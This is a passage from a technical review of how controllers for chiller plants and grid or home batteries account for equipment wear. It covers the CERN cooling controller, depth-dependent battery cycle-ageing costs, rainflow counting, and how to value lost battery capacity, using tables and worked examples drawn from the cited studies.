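A similar division appears in a controller for a plant that helps cool the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Energy-Optimal Predictive Controller for Chiller-Based Cooling Plants of Accelerator Facilities* (Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues, 2025) describes an MPC system whose objective is to minimize the chillers' electricity use. A separate constraint limits how often each chiller can change state, explicitly to reduce wear and perhaps extend its life. The controller's upper level decides every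 30 minutes which chillers run, and the lower level sets temperatures in between. The team planned to have the system compute commands for a couple of months without carrying them out, and to put it in charge of the plant by the end of 2025.

The minimum interval is 30 minutes at CERN and two hours in the tests by Luo and colleagues. CERN lets its operators choose the interval, and Luo and colleagues drew up their constraints with Trane and the facility managers. Neither group derives its interval from records of chiller failures, so it is unclear whether 30 minutes is too short or two hours is longer than needed.

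Other researchers still put a switching penalty in the reward. Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) did so for a four-chiller plant at an Australian university in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*. They calculated that over a two-month evaluation their controller would use 66 megawatt-hours, 28 percent less than the 92 used under the existing rules. So a switching penalty does not always prevent learning. But they report neither the size of the penalty nor the number of starts, so readers cannot judge how much the penalty reduced switching.

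In *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024), Phaidra, which sells AI control for cooling systems, describes its use at a large site in Pennsylvania by Merck, a drug company. In a month-long trial in 2021, staff reviewed the system's recommendations and carried them out by hand. Phaidra reports 16.2 percent less energy use, 50.9 percent less "excess equipment run time" and, as a result, less wear. Shorter running time is not enough to show that wear fell, since a plant can cut its running hours by starting and stopping its machines more often. Phaidra says the system later ran four plants automatically, with smaller gains at first than in the trial, but gives no count of starts.

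Neither Luo and colleagues nor Phaidra publishes maintenance data, such as records of repairs, bearing replacements or compressor failures before and after the change of controller. The CERN system had no maintenance history because it was not yet running the plant. Evidence about energy is easier to find. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), for instance, cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from RL in a working data center. But the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

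Maintenance records from the three-month tests by Luo and colleagues would not have shown whether the learned controller wore out the chillers faster than Trane's rules did. The two controllers ran the plant on alternate days, which is a sensible way to compare energy use because both face similar weather. But every chiller ran under both controllers, so if a bearing failed a year later, no one could tell which controller had worn it out.

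## Batteries that trade on prices: charging for a cycle by its depth

Researchers understand how cycling wears out a battery better than how starts wear out a compressor, because laboratories can charge and discharge small cells until they fail. These tests show that a deep cycle does far more damage than a shallow one. A battery controller can therefore use a wear cost that depends on the depth of each cycle, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used a nearly flat cost per start in their heat pump controllers.

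Many batteries earn money by arbitrage, charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. If the objective includes only this income, the controller will cycle the battery whenever the price difference covers the cost of the energy lost in charging and discharging.

### How use and time age a cell

A lithium-ion cell stores energy by moving lithium between two electrodes. The life it loses through charging and discharging is called cycle ageing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets*, attribute it to cracks that grow in the electrode materials, much as fatigue cracks grow in metal.

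Calendar ageing is the capacity a battery loses over time, even when nobody uses it. It depends mainly on temperature and on how full the battery is, according to *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage* (Xia, Schiele and colleagues, 2026). A controller can slow calendar ageing, but not stop it, by not leaving the battery full for long periods. Operators commonly treat a battery as used up once it holds only 80 percent of its original capacity.

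The depth of a cycle is the share of the battery's capacity that it uses. Xu and colleagues cite tests of a small cell with a nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) electrode, which lasted more than 50,000 cycles at 10 percent depth but only 500 at 100 percent. Over its whole life, the cell handled 35 kilowatt-hours when cycled at 10 percent depth, compared with 3.5 kilowatt-hours at 100 percent.

For their own calculations they use a formula for the fraction of battery life that one cycle of depth δ uses up:

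Φ(δ) = 0.000524 × δ^2.03

Doubling the depth of a cycle multiplies the damage by about four. The life used by different cycles adds up as in Miner's rule, and the battery needs replacing when the total reaches 1. The formula gives these lifetimes:

| Depth of every cycle | Cycles until replacement | Lifetime energy, in full charges |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 204,000 | 20,400 |
| 25% | 31,800 | 8,000 |
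| 50% | 7,800 | 3,900 |
| 80% | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 100% | 1,900 | 1,900 |

The cycle count in the first row is unrealistic, because reaching it would take 560 years at one cycle a day. Xu and colleagues assume a shelf life of ten years, so a battery that makes only shallow cycles would fail from age before it wore out from cycling.

The formula was fitted to one type of cell. It matches the test results for the ratio between deep and shallow cycles, roughly ten to one in energy. But it predicts nearly four times as many full cycles as the tested cell survived, so the shape of the curve looks more reliable than its scale. It also leaves out the effects of current and average charge level, which Xu and colleagues consider small for grid batteries.

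Grid batteries increasingly use a different chemistry, lithium iron phosphate. Xia and colleagues cite a projection that its share of British lithium-ion grid storage will rise from about 60 percent in 2022 to over 70 percent by 2030. A controller for these batteries needs a wear curve fitted to them.

### A higher price for each deeper slice

A controller that plans a day of trading needs a cost for each kilowatt-hour it discharges, but the formula gives a cost for a whole cycle. Xu and colleagues convert the cycle cost into a cost per kilowatt-hour by dividing the battery's capacity into equal slices and assigning a higher cost to each deeper slice.

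Suppose the battery costs R to replace, holds E kilowatt-hours and has J slices. Emptying slice number j deepens the cycle from (j − 1)/J to j/J. The extra life this uses is the difference between Φ at those two depths, and multiplying by R turns it into money. Each slice holds E/J kilowatt-hours, so the wear cost per kilowatt-hour is

c_j = (R × J / E) × [Φ(j/J) − Φ((j − 1)/J)]

With losses, the right-hand side is also divided by the discharge efficiency, because less energy reaches the grid than leaves the cells.

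Take a 10-kilowatt-hour battery that costs $3,000 and has four slices and no losses. A full cycle costs $3,000 × 0.000524, or $1.57. The four slices cost:

| Slice | Depth of cycle | Wear per slice | Wear per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | $0.09 | $0.04 |
| 2 | 25–50% | $0.29 | $0.12 |
| 3 | 50–75% | $0.49 | $0.20 |
| 4 | 75–100% | $0.70 | $0.28 |

Suppose electricity sells in the evening for $0.15 per kilowatt-hour more than it costs at night. A full cycle earns $1.50 and causes $1.57 of wear, so the owner loses $0.07. A half cycle earns $0.75 and causes $0.38 of wear, for a profit of $0.37. The controller chooses the half cycle by comparing the wear cost of each slice, per kilowatt-hour, with the $0.15 price spread. Only the first two of the four slices cost less than that.

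The method also has to handle interrupted cycles. Suppose the battery goes from 100 percent charge to 50, back up to 75, down to 25 and finally back to 100. The first discharge empties slices 1 and 2, which costs $0.38. The partial recharge refills slice 1. The second discharge empties slice 1 again and then slice 3, because slice 2 is still empty. That adds $0.59, for a total of $0.97.

Rainflow counting gives the same total. The swing between 50 and 75 lies inside the larger swing from 100 to 25, so the algorithm finds one cycle of 25 percent depth and one of 75 percent, which cost $0.09 and $0.88. Pricing the two discharges as separate half-depth cycles would give only $0.77. The slice method avoids this error because the empty slices record the unfinished larger cycle.

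The controller empties the slices in order without an explicit rule because the costs are convex, which here means that each deeper slice costs at least as much as the one above it. A program that minimizes cost empties the cheapest slices first, and these are also the shallowest, so its choice matches what happens in the battery. If deeper slices were cheaper, the program would discharge from slice 4 first and price a shallow cycle as though it were only the last part of a deep one. The designer would then have to add yes-or-no variables to enforce the order, which would make the problem much harder to solve.

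Xu and colleagues prove that the total approaches the rainflow result as the slices become thinner. In their simulations the difference was negligible with 16 slices. Their proof adopts the convention that discharging causes all the wear, which makes little difference over a day in which charging and discharging nearly balance.

### Why a flat charge per kilowatt-hour falls short

The simplest wear cost for a battery is a flat charge per kilowatt-hour discharged. It is usually the replacement cost divided by the energy the battery should deliver over its life, but that energy depends on how deep the cycles are. For the $3,000 battery, a rating of 3,000 cycles at 80 percent depth gives 24,000 kilowatt-hours and a charge of $0.125 per kilowatt-hour. A rating based on full cycles gives about 19,000 kilowatt-hours and a charge of $0.157.

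With the $0.15 spread, these two charges lead to opposite decisions:

| Wear cost in the objective | Energy traded (kWh) | Income | True wear | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $1.50 | $1.57 | −$0.07 |
| Flat, $0.125 | 10 | $1.50 | $1.57 | −$0.07 |
| Flat, $0.157 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Four slices | 5 | $0.75 | $0.38 | $0.37 |
| Exact curve | 4.8 | $0.72 | $0.36 | $0.37 |

Tuning the flat wear charge does not produce the best plan, which is a partial cycle. The battery runs a full cycle if the charge is below $0.15 and stays idle if it is above. Setting a separate charge for each of four slices of depth brings the profit within a tenth of a cent of the best possible.

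Xu and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a large battery in southeast Massachusetts, using electricity prices from 2015. It could store 12.5 megawatt-hours and cost $300 per kilowatt-hour to replace, as in the example above, or $3.75 million in total. They compared no wear cost, a single slice (which is a flat charge based on full cycles) and 16 slices. Prices changed every five minutes in the real-time market and were much steadier in the day-ahead market. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars a year:

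| Market | Wear cost | Income | True cycle wear | Reported profit | Battery life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | None | 789 | 2,888 | −2,101 | 1.1 |
| Real-time | Flat | 304 | 81 | 223 | 8.2 |
| Real-time | 16 slices | 372 | 96 | 276 | 8.0 |
| Day-ahead | None | 139 | 914 | −775 | 2.9 |
| Day-ahead | Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Day-ahead | 16 slices | 21 | 11 | 10 | 9.7 |

Without a wear cost, the controller earned the highest income in both markets but caused several times as much wear. In the real-time market, it used up 77 percent of the battery's life in a year. The flat charge prevented about 98 percent of the resulting loss, so including a wear cost mattered far more than getting its shape right. However, the flat charge earned about a fifth less profit than the 16-slice charge in the real-time market, and it kept the battery idle all year in the day-ahead market.

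The wear cost also shifted the battery's income toward reserve, a service in which grid operators pay some suppliers to stand ready in case of a shortfall. Xu and colleagues assume that reserve causes no cycle ageing. In a version of the real-time market with hourly settlement, reserve provided 30 percent of income without a wear cost and 74 percent with a 16-slice wear cost.

These profits are upper bounds, because the simulated controller knew all prices in advance. They also leave out calendar ageing, which at 10 percent of the battery's life a year would cost another $375,000, more than the profit in any row. But the battery ages this way whether or not it trades, so this cost does not affect which trades are worth making. All the wear costs here are based on the price of a replacement, but *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (Umenberger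 and Osguthorpe Rasmussen, 2026) argues that the loss that matters to an owner may be future income.

The controller without a wear cost is an extreme case. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen note that early work limited or penalized simple proxies for wear, such as the number of cycles a day, their depth or the total energy moved. A limit on daily cycles would have prevented the worst losses in the table. Xu and colleagues object that such a limit would also stop the battery from cycling several times on days when prices swing widely and each cycle earns enough to cover its wear.

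### Why exact counting resists optimization

The slice method approximates the rainflow cost. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Convex Cycle-based Degradation Model for Battery Energy Storage Planning and Operation* why using rainflow counting itself in the objective is harder. Rainflow counting is a procedure, so a standard solver has no formula to work with. The cost of discharging in one hour also depends on what the battery did earlier and will do later. Finally, the cost curve has kinks where one cycle meets another, so an optimizer has no single slope to use at those points.

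Shi and colleagues nevertheless prove that the rainflow cost is convex whenever the life-loss function is. This means that the average of two charging schedules never costs more than the average of their two costs. A search that keeps lowering the cost will therefore approach the best schedule, without getting stuck at one that is only better than similar schedules. Their algorithm does this despite the kinks in the cost function.

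*End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026) calls the same kind of cost nonconvex. The disagreement with Xu and colleagues may come from how the two papers count unfinished cycles. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues describe counting an unpaired discharge as half a cycle and an unpaired charge as nothing, while Xu and colleagues count an unpaired discharge as a whole cycle.

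The half-weight rule can make the cost jump. Suppose the $3,000 battery goes from 90 percent charge to 20, up to 89 and then down to 21. The algorithm finds two unpaired discharges and puts the wear cost at about $0.74. If the last discharge ends at 19 percent instead, the swing between 20 and 89 becomes a complete cycle inside a larger one, and the cost rises to about $1.13, although the battery has discharged only two percentage points further. This jump makes the cost non-convex, but it comes from the half-weight rule and not from rainflow counting itself.

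Even with a convex wear cost, the full problem is hard to solve when the battery must either charge, discharge or rest in each period, because the solver has to search through combinations of these choices.

### Training a neural network on the exact count

Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues do most of the computing in advance by training a neural network to turn a day's forecast of solar output, household demand and prices into a charging schedule in one pass. Each training step requires calculating how the cost would change if the charge level at each moment were slightly higher or lower.

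Their solution, a differentiable rainflow layer, first runs the ordinary algorithm on the schedule. The cost of each cycle it finds depends only on the cycle's highest and lowest charge levels, and a small enough change to the schedule doesn't alter which peaks are paired with which troughs. The slope of the cost is therefore easy to calculate at the turning points. For the $3,000 battery, deepening a half cycle costs about $0.16 per additional kilowatt-hour.

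At all other moments the slope is zero, so the network has very little to learn from. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues therefore mix in the slope of a proxy, the sum of the changes in charge between consecutive moments, each raised to the power 2.03. The proxy has a slope everywhere but understates deep cycles, because a full discharge in four equal steps counts for only about a quarter as much as one in a single step. In a trial on 50 schedules, an even mixture reduced the rainflow cost faster than either slope alone.

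They first compared several methods on ten synthetic test days. All the schedules received a wear bill from the exact count afterwards. The costs below are in dollars and appear to be daily averages:

| Method | Electricity | Wear | Total | Difference from slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver with 16 slices | 28.55 | 0.58 | 29.13 | – |
| Solver with flat charge | 28.52 | 1.29 | 29.81 | +2.3% |
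| Network trained on exact count | 29.01 | 0.62 | 29.63 | +1.7% |
| Network trained on slice costs | 31.35 | 0.15 | 31.50 | +8.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 34.18 | 0.16 | 34.34 | +17.9% |

The flat charge saved three cents of electricity compared with the slices but caused 71 cents more wear. The flat charge in Massachusetts had the opposite fault and made the battery too cautious. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues did not run a controller without a wear cost, so their results do not show the loss from ignoring wear.

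The two networks had the same design, and Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues take the difference between them as the value of training on the exact count. The difference does show that this network learned better from the exact count, but the solver that used the slice costs had the lowest total of all, so they are not a poor objective. A search that optimized the exact count directly took about an hour per day of data, and on the three days the researchers tried, its total was still 3.4 percent higher than with the slice costs.

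### The fleet test

The main test used a year of data from ten homes with solar panels in California, Colorado and Arizona, or 3,650 battery-days. Each home had a simulated 10-kilowatt-hour NMC battery. The solver with slices took 9.7 hours to compute all the schedules, while the network took 62 seconds, which is 564 times faster. The network's schedules cost 3.33 percent more in total.

That percentage makes the gap look small because most of the total is household electricity costs that no battery could avoid. Without batteries, the ten homes would have spent $20,600. The solver reduced this to $16,000 including wear, a saving of $4,600, and the network reduced it to $16,533, a saving of $4,067. The network therefore saved about 12 percent less than the solver. Most of this difference came from less profitable trading, since the network's wear cost was only 5 percent higher than the solver's.

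The network had also been trained on the same 3,650 battery-days used in the test, so the test does not show how well it would work in a new home or a new year. An earlier version was trained on one California home, with some synthetic data added. Its costs were 0.36 percent above the solver's in that home and 11.3 percent above across all ten homes. But the training home accounted for nearly half of the fleet's costs, and the gap was about 21 percent in the nine homes not used in training.

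The speed matters less for a single home. The solver needed under ten seconds per battery-day, fast enough for a schedule that changes once a day, and training the network took 8.5 hours. The speed would be more useful to a company that manages thousands of batteries and revises their schedules often.

In a follow-up study, *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch*, Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and Hobbs (2026) let the network make a new plan every hour from the battery's actual charge level. Over seven days, its costs were 6.9 percent higher than those of an MPC controller that re-solved the slice problem each hour. The network took 0.11 seconds per step and the MPC controller took 2.7 seconds, so both were easily fast enough to control one battery.

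### Reinforcement learning and the delayed wear bill

The RL controller performed worst in the ten-day comparison, although its reward included the right costs. It used PPO, one of the two algorithms from the heat pump experiment. Its reward included the cost of electricity at every step but the cost of wear only at the end of the day, after 96 decisions. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues think the controller could not link the wear cost to the decisions that caused it, and so never learned the long stretches of charging and discharging that arbitrage requires. A reward based on slice costs would include part of the wear cost at every discharge, provided the controller could observe which slices were empty. The researchers did not try this with PPO.

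In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, Holtorf and Shin (2026) point out that a battery's trading income arrives within minutes or hours while the cost of ageing emerges over years, and that reinforcement learning methods struggle to learn across such a gap. They instead calculate in advance what the battery is worth at each level of health and charge, and use those values to guide each trade. On historical market data, this earned at least 10 percent more than the strategies they compared it with.

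Another approach is to convert lost battery health into money at every step. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems for RL, includes a trading battery whose reward does this using the battery's replacement cost. The measure of health includes calendar ageing, so part of the penalty applies whatever the controller does.

A controller may also need more than one wear cost. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to schedule a building's own battery together with those of parked electric cars. Stationary batteries mostly use lithium iron phosphate, while car batteries mostly use nickel manganese cobalt, which typically costs more and wears out sooner, so the two need separate wear models. The building pays for the wear it causes to the cars' batteries.

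To find the loss from ignoring wear, researchers have to run a controller without the wear cost and then count the cost of the wear it caused, as Xu and colleagues did. They can also compare battery life. *Intraday Battery Dispatch for Hybrid Renewable Energy Assets* (2025) studies a battery that helps a renewable power plant deliver its promised output. Adding a penalty for deep cycles extended the battery's estimated life from about 5 years to about 12, but the battery also responded less strongly when the plant missed its target. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on how much the battery would earn in the seven extra years.

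## Grid batteries over their lifetime: what lost capacity is worth

A wear curve gives the share of a battery's life that each cycle uses up. The controller also needs a monetary value for that life, and most studies derive it from the battery's price. They divide the price by the capacity the battery will lose before its owner retires it. A $1,000 battery that retires at 80 percent of its original capacity has 20 percentage points to lose, so each point costs $50. By this rule, losing ten points costs $500, or half the battery's price.

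*Averaging favors MPC* (2025), a study of home batteries, applies the rule as a flat charge of €0.084 per kilowatt-hour discharged. It assumes that a €4,000 battery will resell for €400 once it has worn down to 60 percent of its original capacity.

But the purchase price is a sunk cost, which the owner can't recover by running the battery differently. With each point of capacity, the owner loses the income it would have earned later. The remaining capacity would be nearly worthless, whatever it had cost, if electricity prices became so steady that batteries earned almost nothing, and it would be worth far more if price swings doubled.

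### Multiplying the usual wear cost

Kumtepeli, Hesse and colleagues (2024), in *Depreciation Cost is a Poor Proxy for Revenue Lost to Aging*, measured how much this difference matters. They simulated a grid battery trading on an intraday electricity market. Its controller planned a week ahead in 15-minute steps and made a new plan every day until capacity fell to 80 percent. They kept the ageing model simple enough for the optimizer to use an exact copy of it. The controller therefore predicted the capacity loss from each plan exactly, but the value it assigned to that capacity could still be wrong.

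The controller minimized this sum:

net cost of electricity + λ × (purchase price / 20) × points of capacity lost

With λ = 1, this is the usual rule. Kumtepeli and colleagues simulated the battery's whole life at many values of λ and compared the total income. At zero interest the best value was about 6, which would mean $300 per point for the $1,000 battery. At 5 percent interest it was about 3, or $150 per point. With the usual wear cost, the controller traded too much and wore the battery out too soon. They report that a mismatch between the wear cost and the lost future income can reduce profit by 30 to 50 percent, even with a perfect ageing model.

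### Why the best wear cost follows lifetime income

Kumtepeli and colleagues noticed that the best multiplier was close to the battery's lifetime income, discounted for interest, divided by its purchase price. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the $1,000 battery can follow one of three trading plans. The figures below include one point a year of calendar ageing.

| Plan | Points lost per year | Income per year | Life (years) | Lifetime income | Income per point |
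|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 1.5 | $200 | 13.3 | $2,667 | $133 |
| Moderate | 2 | $300 | 10 | $3,000 | $150 |
| Heavy | 4 | $420 | 5 | $2,100 | $105 |

The controller subtracts the wear cost from each plan's yearly income and selects the plan with the highest result. At $50 per point, it selects the heavy plan, which yields $220 a year after wear, against $200 for the moderate plan and $125 for the gentle one. The owner then earns 30 percent less over the battery's life than under the moderate plan. At $150 per point, the moderate plan breaks even and the other two lose money, so the controller selects the moderate plan. At $250 per point, it selects the gentle plan, which also earns less over the battery's life than the moderate one.

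The battery can lose only a fixed amount of capacity, so at zero interest the owner earns the most by maximizing income per point of capacity lost. An extra trade is worth making only if it earns more per point than the battery's lifetime average, because otherwise it uses up capacity that could earn more later. The wear cost should therefore equal the best plan's average income per point, which is $3,000 / 20, or $150. This is three times the usual $50 because the lifetime income is three times the purchase price.

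### Learning the wear cost from experience

The owner does not know a battery's lifetime income until the battery reaches the end of its life, so Kumtepeli and colleagues estimate the wear cost with a moving average. After each planning step, the controller records the income it earned per unit of capacity lost and uses the average of recent records as its next wear cost.

In the example, a controller that starts with a wear cost of $50 per point follows the heavy plan, which earns $105 per point. When the wear cost is then set to $105, the moderate plan looks best. That plan earns $150 per point, and the wear cost settles at $150.

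In the simulation, the moving average reached a reasonable value within a week. With a one-year window, the battery earned €1,528.9 per kilowatt-hour of capacity, compared with €1,529.3 for the best fixed multiplier. The conditions were unusually favourable, and Kumtepeli and colleagues warn that the method depends on them. The simulation repeated one year of prices throughout the battery's life, so past income predicted future income very well. The controller also had reliable price forecasts, and the battery aged slowly and smoothly.

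Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen combine a similar average with a correction. They give the battery a daily wear allowance, which is the total permitted wear divided by the number of days the battery has to last. The correction raises the wear cost after a day that exceeds the allowance and lowers it after a day that stays below. They prove that if every day's prices and ageing are random draws from the same distribution, the average daily shortfall in income compared with perfect foresight shrinks towards zero over time. If prices can change in any way, their method guarantees only a fixed fraction of the best possible income.

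### When the usual wear cost is too high

He, Kar and colleagues (2019), in *Power System Dispatch with Marginal Degradation Cost of Battery Storage*, found that the cost assigned to wear can also be too high. They simulated a small power system with a wind farm, a thermal power plant and a 200-megawatt-hour battery, and applied a wear cost to every megawatt-hour that went into or out of the battery. A wear cost based on the battery's purchase price came to about $17 per megawatt-hour, even though it counted only 30 percent of that price. The best wear cost was about $7 per megawatt-hour in the first year and rose to about $13 in the fifteenth.

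With the best wear costs, the battery saved the system $9.4 million over its life. With a wear cost of $17, it saved $4.1 million, because the controller reserved the battery for more valuable opportunities while calendar ageing wore it out.

The relation that Kumtepeli and colleagues later found also fits this case. The battery could handle 1.2 million megawatt-hours in its life, so its $9.4 million of savings comes to about $7.80 per megawatt-hour, close to the best wear cost in the first year. At the assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, the battery would have cost $40 million, more than four times what it saved, so a wear cost based on that price was too high. The best wear cost also rises in a straight line with the running cost of the thermal plant, as He and colleagues found, so it depends on what else is on the grid.

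In *Increasing the lifetime profitability of battery energy storage systems*, Collath, Cornejo and colleagues (2023) show that a battery earns less over its lifetime when its controller sets the cost of wear too low or too high. They simulated a 1.2-megawatt-hour lithium iron phosphate battery trading on the German intraday market for up to 12 years, repeating 2021 prices each year. They state the wear cost in euros per kilowatt-hour of capacity, so it can be compared directly with a purchase price.

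| Wear cost (€/kWh) | Full cycles | Condition of the battery | Trading profit (€/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,526 | Worn out after 3 years | 222 |
| 538 (best) | 2,477 | Worn out after 12 years | 400 |
| 1,000 | 853 | 86.7% capacity after 12 years | 213 |

Setting the wear cost at nearly twice its best value left the owner slightly worse off than having no wear cost. The controller made only the most lucrative trades, which averaged €300 per cycle for the whole battery, compared with €48 with no wear cost. It made so few trades that a third of the permitted capacity loss was still unused after 12 years.

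### Owners who replace their batteries

All three simulations follow one battery to the end of its life or of a fixed period. The calculation changes if the owner will replace the battery when it wears out. In the example with three plans, the heavy plan needs a new $1,000 battery every five years, which costs $200 a year and leaves $220 a year. The moderate plan needs one every ten years and leaves $200 a year. At zero interest, the heavy plan is then the best of the three, and $50 per point is the right wear cost.

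He and colleagues argue that neither the purchase price nor the replacement cost should generally affect how a battery runs, because both are long-term costs. This is convincing for the purchase price, which has already been spent, but the replacement cost is still to come, and gentler use postpones it.

A multiplier of 6 is therefore correct only if nobody will replace the battery. That is an odd assumption, because the owner of a battery that earns six times its price would normally want another. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen note that developers also add new cells over time to make up for lost capacity. An owner who can restore a point of capacity for $50 should not give up $150 of income to preserve it. In the power system that He and colleagues simulated, by contrast, the battery saves less than a quarter of its price, so nobody would replace it, and the lost savings are the right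 measure of what the lost capacity is worth.

As a rough guide, the wear cost should be the lower of the income that the lost capacity would have earned and the future cost of replacing it. The loss of 30 to 50 percent applies to an owner who runs one battery and then stops. An owner who keeps replacing batteries could lose money by applying the multiplier.

### Interest and the timing of wear

Wear today mostly reduces income late in the battery's life. At 5 percent interest, $150 of income ten years from now is worth $92 today, and at 7.5 percent it is worth $73. The best wear cost therefore falls as the interest rate rises. When Collath and colleagues allowed the battery to run for up to 20 years, raising the interest rate from zero to 7.5 percent lowered the best wear cost from €825 to €250 per kilowatt-hour and the best lifetime from 20 years to 8.7.

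The wear cost should also rise as the battery ages, because the lost income is then closer in time. In one version of their controller, Collath and colleagues raised it by 7.5 percent a year, so after 16 years it was 3.18 times its starting value. This increased the present value of the profit by only about 2 percent. In the study by He and colleagues, the best wear cost rose more slowly than their interest rate of 7 percent, because early wear also leaves less capacity in every later year.

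A larger problem came from measuring wear in points of capacity. In Collath and colleagues' laboratory model, capacity loss from cycling grows with the square root of the number of cycles, so it slows over time. A cell that aged only in this way would lose its first point in 0.25 percent of its life and its twentieth in almost 10 percent. A fixed wear cost per point therefore makes the first cycles look extremely expensive.

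A controller that followed this curve earned €5,400 in its first year and €48,900 in its tenth. Collath and colleagues then had it always assume that each kind of ageing had already taken 5 percent of the battery's capacity, which raised the present value of the profit by 16.6 percent. The less accurate ageing model led to better decisions because it spread the wear cost more evenly over the battery's life.

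### Unknown prices and an arbitrary end of life

Future electricity prices affect the wear cost more than anything else in these studies. Collath and colleagues repeated their 12-year simulation with prices from four different years:

| Year of prices | Average price (€/MWh) | Best wear cost (€/kWh) | Trading profit (€/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38 | 225 | 168 |
| 2020 | 32 | 288 | 227 |
| 2021 | 97 | 538 | 400 |
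| 2022 | 236 | 1,225 | 872 |

The best wear cost for 2022 was more than five times the best one for 2019. Collath and colleagues cite battery prices of $340 to $580 per kilowatt-hour for 2022. A wear cost in that range would have happened to suit 2021 electricity prices, but it would have been too high for 2019 and less than half the best value for 2022.

The best wear cost was 27 to 40 percent above the trading profit in every year. The two rise together, as Kumtepeli and colleagues would expect. Exact equality would be surprising, because this version of the controller put a cost on cycling only and the simulation stopped after 12 years.

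The wear cost does not have to be exact. At 7.5 percent interest and 2021 prices, wear costs of €250 and €400 per kilowatt-hour both gave a present value of about €265. A moderate error in forecasting prices may therefore cost little, although prices changed much more than that between 2019 and 2022.

A battery's end of life is partly a convention. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen put it between 65 and 80 percent of original capacity, while the home battery with the €0.084 wear cost had a limit of 60 percent. Under the usual rule, lowering the limit from 80 to 60 percent halves the wear cost of the $1,000 battery, from $50 to $25 per percentage point of lost capacity, even though the battery and its income are the same.

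*The Economic End of Life of Electrochemical Energy Storage* (He, Ciez and colleagues, 2018) suggests retiring a battery when its yearly income no longer covers fixed costs such as rent, insurance and labour. They simulated a battery that traded at California's 2016 prices. With fixed costs of $9 a year per kilowatt of power, it stayed profitable until it reached its physical limit in the eighth year. At $16 it lost money from the sixth year, and at $27 it was worth running for only one year. Any capacity left when the battery becomes unprofitable is worthless to the owner in that market, so the owner gains nothing if the controller gave up earlier income to preserve it.

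The owner's financing can set an even earlier date. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen give the example of a developer who has funding for five years and a battery that could last 15 with gentle use. If the battery may lose 20 percentage points of capacity in total, it can lose four points a year over five years but only 1.3 a year over 15.

### Sudden capacity loss and errors in measuring health

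Many lithium-ion cells reach a knee point late in life, often at 70 or 80 percent of their original capacity, after which they lose capacity much faster. Capacity lost shortly before the knee is worth more than the usual rule implies, because losing it brings the sudden decline closer. A moving average of past income and wear would not detect this in time.

The simulations are of little help in estimating how much the knee point costs. Collath and colleagues used an ageing model that had been validated only down to about 80 percent of original capacity, and its square-root curve makes capacity loss slow down with use. Kumtepeli and colleagues assume smooth ageing and leave the knee to future work.

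A controller that learns its wear cost from experience also needs an estimate of how much capacity the battery has lost. A battery that loses 20 percentage points of capacity in 12 years loses about 0.03 points a week, so an error of one point in the estimate equals about seven months of average ageing. In their study of economic end of life, He and colleagues point out that measured capacity depends on the current used in the test. Kumtepeli and colleagues avoided the problem because their simulator calculated the loss at each step. On a real battery, the controller would have to divide each week's income by a loss too small to measure, or rely on a model of ageing. None of these studies measures the error on a working grid battery.

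The models may also be wrong. *Using Battery Aging Data to Prepare BESS for Wholesale Energy Markets*, a Power Magazine article by staff of the battery software company TWAICE, claims that suppliers' ageing curves are often too cautious. TWAICE sells the simulation software that the article recommends. In the company's simulations, a battery that combined day-ahead and intraday trading had about 92.5 percent of its capacity left after 12 weeks and still had more than 90 percent after ten years. These figures seem inconsistent unless the shorter simulation began with a worn battery, because a new one would have lost about 7.5 points in 12 weeks and then fewer than 2.5 in the rest of the decade.

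### Studies from 2025 and 2026

A recent simulation by Xia and colleagues, based on British market data, agrees with the main findings. The simulated battery both trades electricity and helps keep the grid's frequency steady. Including ageing in the objective raised lifetime revenue by up to 32 percent compared with ignoring it, and a more accurate ageing model raised it by up to 16 percent compared with simpler ones. Collath and colleagues had found a gain of 29 percent when they replaced a flat wear cost per cycle with a detailed ageing model and chose the best wear cost for each. Xia and colleagues also found that high interest rates favour heavier use, and that the most profitable mix of services changes as the battery ages, so a strategy chosen for a new battery will not stay the best one.

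Butt and Verba (2026), in *Hidden Degradation Costs in Energy-Cost-Only HEMS Optimisation*, simulated home batteries whose model predictive controllers minimized only the energy bill. They tried three battery sizes and three solar array sizes, and calculated the cost of wear afterwards. The cost of wear exceeded the energy savings by up to 1,060 percent.

A figure that high presumably reflects the battery's purchase price rather than the income it could still earn. A home battery that saves very little has little future income to lose, so its wear would cost much less if measured by lost income. The result is still a good reason not to buy such a battery. But for an owner who already has one and does not plan to replace it, a wear cost based on the purchase price could leave the battery idle while it ages anyway.

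These recent studies are all simulations too. A field test would have to run similar batteries with different wear costs until they wore out, which could take a decade or more, and electricity prices in that decade might not predict later prices well.

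## The dispute over battery wear in the PJM electricity market

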